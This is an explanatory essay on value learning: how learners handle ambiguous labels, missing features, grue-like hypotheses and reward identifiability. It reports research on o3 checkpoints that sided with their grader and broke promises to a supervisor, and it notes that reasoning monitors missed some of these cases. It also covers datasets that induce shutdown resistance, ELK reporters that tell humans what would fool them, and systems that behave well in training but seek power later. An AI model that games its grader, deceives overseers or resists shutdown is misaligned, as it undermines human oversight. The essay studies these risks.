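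The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might prefer double quotation marks in code and users single ones. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed, then compared the copies' behavior.

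The documents had to describe both parties' preferences. In preliminary tests, when they described only one party's preference, models often inferred that the other party would want the same. A model might then adopt double quotation marks either to please the grader or because it had inferred that users liked them.

Let *R* be the rate at which a copy shows some behavior *f*. The measure is

Δ = logit *R*(grader wants *f*, other party doesn't) − logit *R*(other party wants *f*, grader doesn't),

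where logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and then tried to recover which was which. This worked for all three on short Python tasks. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training of that model.

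They then applied the method to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

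| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents. It mostly stopped when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though, according to the same documents, leadership did not.

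The trend also appeared in harmless questions of coding style. Across 14 tests and four checkpoints, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, leadership and a fictional European law, while their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests, but results were mixed in the other two. The checkpoints had no safety training, so these results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

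Models usually settle on a reading silently, but reward-seeking is a partial exception. In tests designed to provoke it, the early and late o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in their written reasoning in 30% to 32% of cases, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Reading a model's reasoning would catch some of these cases and miss others. Stating the conflict openly in a prompt is also unreliable. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized the prompt as a test and sided with the user.

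### Can anyone see the problem in the data beforehand?

All these discoveries came after training. It would be better to read a dataset and predict what else a model will learn from it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people and models can do this.

The first step was to collect many surprising datasets by automated search. The search favored datasets that looked ordinary but made a small model show one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. The final collection has 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 prompts and answers.

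Twenty-one machine learning researchers then made 168 predictions about 64 of these datasets, choosing from the list of eight behaviors. They saw ten examples from each dataset and could open the rest. Most datasets caused several of the behaviors, so the study scored the predictions in two ways.

| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behavior that the dataset causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
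| Only the behavior that the search aimed for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The 86% overstates GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. When the model missed the intended behavior, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets happened to cause. Someone who gave that answer every time, without reading any data, would have scored 67% and beaten the researchers. The second row is more informative. The model scored 57% where guessing would give 12.5%, so it had some ability to predict what training would do. Larger models were not always better at this.

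The task was easier than a developer's in one respect, because the right answer was always on a list of eight. In a harder version, Claude Opus 4.8 had to name four possible side effects of each dataset without a list. For 19% of the whole collection, none of the four matched the intended behavior. The rest had a match of some kind, but a developer would have to test all four guesses to find out which was right. However, the search favored datasets that were hard for a model to predict, so typical training data may be easier. Typical datasets are also far larger, and Ye and colleagues warn that explanations of their small artificial datasets may not apply to them.

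Perfect prediction from the data alone may be impossible, because some datasets did not produce their side effect again when the researchers repeated the training. In five other models, the side effect appeared every time for 84% of the datasets where all the automated judges had predicted it, compared with 53% of those where all of them had missed it. What a model learns depends partly on the model, as with the OLMo 3 checkpoints.

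Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples into a prompt for the original GPT-4.1 and asked it about unrelated topics. Its answers shifted in the same direction as after fine-tuning, but less far. A developer could use this test before training to preview how the examples would affect a particular model, but should expect training to have a stronger effect, especially on extreme answers.

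The preview only covers the topics the developer asks about. A developer who never thinks to ask about criminal justice won't discover that economics training changes the model's answers on it. A model's guesses about side effects could supply some of the missing questions. The developer could collect a few dozen guesses, test each with a preview, and add examples wherever the answers shift in unintended ways.

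## What if the right concept is missing, or no label can settle the matter?

A learner can be uncertain only between concepts it can represent, just as a developer's preview covers only the topics the developer thinks to test.

### A learner that cannot represent minds

Suppose the designers of the four-scene system leave out the feature "has a mind". Three features remain, so there are 2^3 = 8 possible descriptions of a scene and 2^8 = 256 hypotheses. The four labels settle four of the descriptions, which leaves 2^4 = 16 consistent hypotheses. A smiling puppet in a valley in still air has the same description as the first labeled scene, so it counts as good under all 16.

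The learner therefore detects no ambiguity, because its prediction for the puppet has zero entropy and it expects to gain no information by asking. Even a KWIK learner, whose guarantee requires the true concept to be on its list, would answer "good" rather than abstain. A Bayesian classifier can automatically become uncertain about the right cases if it has the right variables, such as one for how much brightness matters in pictures of tanks, as Taylor and colleagues note, but those variables are hard to find.

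If someone shows the learner a puppet and calls it "not good", two scenes with the same description have opposite labels. A single conflict like this could be a labeling mistake. If a person judges ten smiling people and ten smiling puppets, all with the same description, and calls only the people good, mistakes are a much less likely explanation. At a 10% mistake rate, the chance that mistakes alone would produce such an even split is about 6 in a million. The learner would then have strong evidence that it lacks a feature, but would not know which one. The original four scenes provide no such evidence, because none of them contains a puppet.

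### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

Robots can look for the same kind of poor fit in demonstrations. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, point out that a robot that tracks its uncertainty usually asks which hypothesis is correct, and never whether *any* of them is. Their robot describes a movement *x* by features Φ(*x*) and gives it a cost, θ · Φ(*x*), where θ is a set of weights with a fixed overall size. The probability that a person demonstrates *x* is

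*P*(*x* | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β θ · Φ(*x*)).

Here β measures how closely people's movements follow the modeled costs. Earlier methods fixed β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with θ and treat it as the robot's confidence that it understands the person. Suppose a demonstration costs 5 units more than the lowest-cost movement under every θ. If β is 1, the demonstration is about 150 times less likely than that movement, but if β is 0, all movements are equally likely. The demonstration is evidence for a β near 0, where every θ makes nearly the same predictions, so the robot learns almost nothing about the weights. If β is probably low whatever θ is, the robot can stop and ask what the person meant.

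To test this, twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included three features: how efficiently the arm moved, its distance from the table and its distance from a laptop.

| What people tried to do | Was this among the robot's features? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | The right weights, with high confidence for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
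| Avoid their own body | No | No clear weights, with low confidence |
| Avoid their own body, from a different position | No | "Avoid the laptop", with high confidence for some demonstrations |
| Stay close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

The third row shows how the method can fail. From the new position, some people who moved the cup away from their bodies also moved it away from the laptop, so a wrong hypothesis explained their movements well. Other people passed close to the laptop, and with all 12 demonstrations the robot's confidence stayed fairly low. More varied evidence can expose a wrong concept only if some of it conflicts with that concept. In the four scenes, every label fits "looks happy" perfectly, so a test of fit would only make the learner more confident.

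Low confidence can also be a false alarm. In the last row, the robot expected people to lower the cup to the table immediately and keep it there, but most people lowered it gradually.

Giving the learner more hypotheses makes it more likely that the right one is among them. It also makes poor fit harder to notice because, as Bobu and colleagues warn, a richer space is more likely to contain a wrong hypothesis that explains the evidence fairly well. A large neural network can fit almost any set of labels, so it may rarely show a poor fit.

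A learner that notices a poor fit still has to decide what to do about it. In another test, people pushed the arm to keep the cup upright, but the robot's only feature was distance to the table. With a fixed β, the robot misread the pushes as information about that distance and moved erratically. With an estimated β, it largely ignored them. That was an improvement for the robot, but a value learner that ignored objections to puppets would discard its only sign that a feature was missing. It should ask about the objections instead, and the answer would have to supply the new feature. More recent methods, such as those in *Robots That Know What to Ask* and *Asking Smarter Questions*, don't remove this need, because they can't find a feature that is missing from their initial list.

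### When a better theory breaks the labels

A feature that worked during training can also stop working. Soares imagines programmers who want a system to produce diamond. They think of matter as made of atoms, so they label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They also write a tool that finds atoms in the system's model of the world. The system then discovers nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms. The tool finds no carbon, so every outcome scores zero.

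Suppose the system assigns 99.9% probability to nuclear physics and 0.1% to a world where indivisible carbon atoms are hidden somewhere. If nuclear physics is right, the tool values every plan at zero. The system therefore chooses the plan that would produce the most diamond in the other world, so its actions depend entirely on a theory it considers almost certainly false.

The system could detect this failure by applying its new model to the old labeled examples and checking whether the samples labeled as diamond still contain any diamond. Repairing the concept is harder. Soares suggests that the system could infer a description of whatever the programmers had labeled, then reinterpret the labels each time its model improves. This would require a better understanding of models that describe the world on several levels at once, since people rarely think about everyday things as collections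 of atoms.

Reinterpreting the labels can create new ambiguity. Almost all natural carbon nuclei have six protons and either six or seven neutrons, so labels on natural diamonds do not settle whether a crystal of carbon with eight neutrons is diamond, though a chemist would say it is. "Has a mind" could also become ambiguous. If a system came to model people as networks of cells, several patterns in those networks might match every person in the training data, while only some of them match a puppet controlled by a computer.

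### What is true and what a person would believe

Sometimes the system can represent the right concept, but people's labels can't select it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its *predictor* forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions, and people watch the forecast video and judge whether the diamond is safe. But a thief could take the diamond and make the camera show it still in place. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

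The researchers at the Alignment Research Center ask how to train a *reporter* that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions about the vault. People can label the cases they understand, but at least two reporters would fit all those labels. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor represents as happening. A *human simulator* gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video. The two disagree only when a person would be fooled. A person can judge a smiling puppet once someone asks about it, but a person asked about a well-hidden theft would still give the wrong answer.

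Labeling mistakes make this worse. Suppose people label 1,000 cases, and a convincing fake fools them in ten of them. A learner that allows for random errors in 1% of labels would favor the human simulator over the direct translator by 99^10 to 1, or about 10^20 to 1, because the simulator predicts those ten mistakes and the translator does not.

Asking more people helps only if they make different mistakes. If eleven people each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. But if lifelike puppets fool all eleven in the same 10% of cases, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Asking again would not reveal the problem, because everyone would give the same answer and appear to share a settled concept.

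Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to train the reporter to be a direct translator and looked for a plausible situation in which each would fail. The table lists six of them.

| Proposed method | Why it might favor the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Have someone tamper with the vault and label the result | That person knows what a viewer would miss | The simulator could draw better conclusions than any viewer while still using only human concepts |
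| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding | People could label harder cases correctly | The predictor may learn things more cheaply than assistants can explain them |
| Penalize complexity | Translating may be simpler than modeling a person | The larger the predictor's model, the more complex the translation may be |
| Penalize computation | The predictor has already worked out what happened | Simulating a person may still take less work on the training cases |
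| Penalize use of the predictor's final steps | The predictor works out the theft before the video | It may be clear that nobody would notice a theft before it is clear whether one will happen |
| Check that answers to different questions are consistent | The simulator treats each case separately | A reporter could learn to give consistent false answers |

Each of these methods failed on at least one counterexample, but some were not ruled out entirely. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a set of training cases on which honest translation takes much less computation, and they thought consistency checks might help create one. They also saw promise in penalizing reporters that would work with many different predictors, since a human simulator needs only the video while a translator depends on the details of one predictor. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists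 at about 50%. A single plausible counterexample is enough to defeat a method in the worst case, so a method that fails this test might still work on real systems.

Højmark and colleagues' later method, which changes what a model believes about its grader, might be adapted to expose some human simulators. If the reporter changes its answer about the diamond after learning that the viewer knows about the camera trick, its answer depended on the viewer. But the method would miss a reporter that always simulated the same typical viewer, because its answer wouldn't change.

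### Grue

Some hypotheses fit every label that anyone could ever collect. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known case in the 1950s. An object is *grue* if it is green and first examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

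Goodman pointed out that "grue" seems artificial only in a language like ours, where its definition has to mention a date. Let *bleen* mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise". Goodman's answer was that people should prefer terms that have worked in many past predictions. In a Bayesian learner, this preference would be part of the prior.

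A hypothesis about a value concept can depend on whether a person has examined the scene. Under one such hypothesis, an examined scene is good only if the figure looks happy and has a mind, but in an unexamined scene, looking happy is enough. If the learner asks about a happy-looking puppet, which has no mind, the person will call it "not good". That answer fits the hypothesis, because asking about a scene makes it an examined one. Since this is true of every scene the learner could ask about, no question can refute the hypothesis.

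A system may have a practical reason to learn a concept that treats examined cases differently from others, even though people would dismiss such a concept as absurd. Christiano and colleagues warn that training could produce a system that behaves well during training and seeks power once in use. Training labels alone can't rule this out, so designers have to rely on a prior against such systems or on evidence about how the system works internally.

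### When is the remaining ambiguity harmless?

A designer may not need to identify a person's values exactly. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test. Let *f*(*R*) be the data that a learner would see if *R* were the true reward function, even with unlimited data, and let *g*(*R*) be what the designer wants to compute from it, such as the best way to act. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of reward functions,

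*f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) implies *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂).

For example, suppose a reward function adds a bonus when a robot enters each room of a house and subtracts it when the robot leaves. With suitable discounting, the bonuses cancel out and never change which route is best. No number of demonstrations of good routes would reveal the bonuses, but this doesn't matter if the robot only has to find good routes.

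Rankings can leave a more harmful ambiguity. Suppose a person ranks a joyful scene above a dull one, and the dull one above a miserable one. Values of 10, 9 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 10, 1 and 0. Now suppose the system must choose between the dull scene for certain and an even chance of the joyful or the miserable one. The gamble is worth 5 under both sets of values, so the system would choose the dull scene if that scene is worth 9 but the gamble if it is worth 1.

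People's mistakes can help here. If people choose the worse of two options more often when the options are close in value, their error rate indicates how far apart the values are. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons with this kind of error can reveal more than error-free ones, but the result depends on unlimited data and an exact model of how people make mistakes.

An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can become serious in another. Suppose a button produces a smiling person half the time and a smiling puppet the other half. The learner can infer only that people value pressing it at 1 on average. The table shows three reward functions that fit this average, and what each implies if the button later produces only puppets.

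| Value of a smiling person | Value of a smiling puppet | Average in training | Average if the button produces only puppets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −98 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the data determine only the expected value of each action, and the probabilities of its outcomes then change, the learned reward can be almost anything wherever those probabilities changed. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on the outcome as well as the action. Designers can reduce this risk by asking people to judge the outcomes, such as the person and the puppet, instead of the button that produces them.

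Observing people in several environments can also help. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes superficial ambiguity, such as the choice of scale for the rewards, from ambiguity caused by seeing too few situations. A learner that can choose the environments can remove the second kind, and the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible states. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) found that two suitably different environments are typically enough if the person's choices follow a known model that includes some randomness. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that one degree of freedom in the reward always remains.

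### Can behavior separate values from irrationality?

These results assume that the learner knows how people turn their values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* *p*, which represents how the person turns those wants into actions, including any biases. Together these produce the person's behavior:

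*p*(*R*) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows π, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. More observations or questions therefore can't help, because π already includes every action and answer the person would give. The table lists five explanations of someone who works to make people happy, all of which predict the same behavior.

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
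|---|---|
| Happy people | Fairly well, with ordinary human biases |
| Unhappy people | By applying the same planner to the reverse of what they want |
| Nothing | By following a fixed rule for every situation |
| To do exactly what they in fact do | By always taking the most rewarding action |
| *Not* to do what they in fact do | By always taking the least rewarding action |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, fails here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. Any such program can also produce the behavior by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines of code can then turn the behavior into any of the last three explanations. Those three are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest possible explanation, provided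 the programming language can express basic operations briefly. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses two signs.

Choosing wrongly could be disastrous. Without assumptions about the planner, anything the system does will incur at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function.

The weaker step in the argument is the claim that the sensible explanation is clearly more complex than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann need this claim to conclude that a preference for simplicity leads to a *wrong* answer, but they offer it as a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments. A sensible explanation must specify many details, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and nobody has found a simple way to infer values from behavior.

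These points show that the sensible explanation is complex, but so is human behavior. The shortest program for a person's behavior might represent what the person wants and how they pursue it, and the sensible explanation would then be among the simplest. The reversed explanation would still be almost as simple. Simplicity can hardly determine which of the two is right, because the difference is a matter of convention. Some engineers write programs that maximize a reward, and others write programs that minimize a loss. The resulting behavior doesn't show whether a high number is good for the person.

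### How much does a learner have to assume?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people value or what counts as rational, which it can't derive from behavior alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

Such assumptions may be modest. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries to learn people's biases from their behavior on several tasks. It assumes that people plan almost optimally, which counts against the possibility that they pursue the opposite of what they want. The assumption could still mislead a learner in situations where people make large, consistent mistakes.

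Looking inside the decision process can provide further evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want his money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both explain her choice. Researchers could tell which was right if they could see whether her reasoning relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. However, they would have to know which parts of her brain represented the cards, a problem much like finding carbon in a new theory of physics.

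A follow-up post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that a short rule can pick out a very complicated set of values. Its example rule searches an agent's code for a part that assigns numbers to histories of events and another that uses those numbers to choose actions. If it finds both, it treats the first part as the agent's reward function, however complicated that part is. No program can make this check correctly for all possible code, but the rule could work for many agents. It would find nothing useful in a human brain, so a rule for people would need more assumptions about how they think. The post argues that such a rule could still be much simpler than the values it identifies.

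Learning from labels already relies on the normative assumption that people usually call a scene "good" because they approve of it. This makes it unlikely that the person who labeled the four scenes wanted misery and reversed every label, but it does not settle whether they would approve of a smiling puppet.
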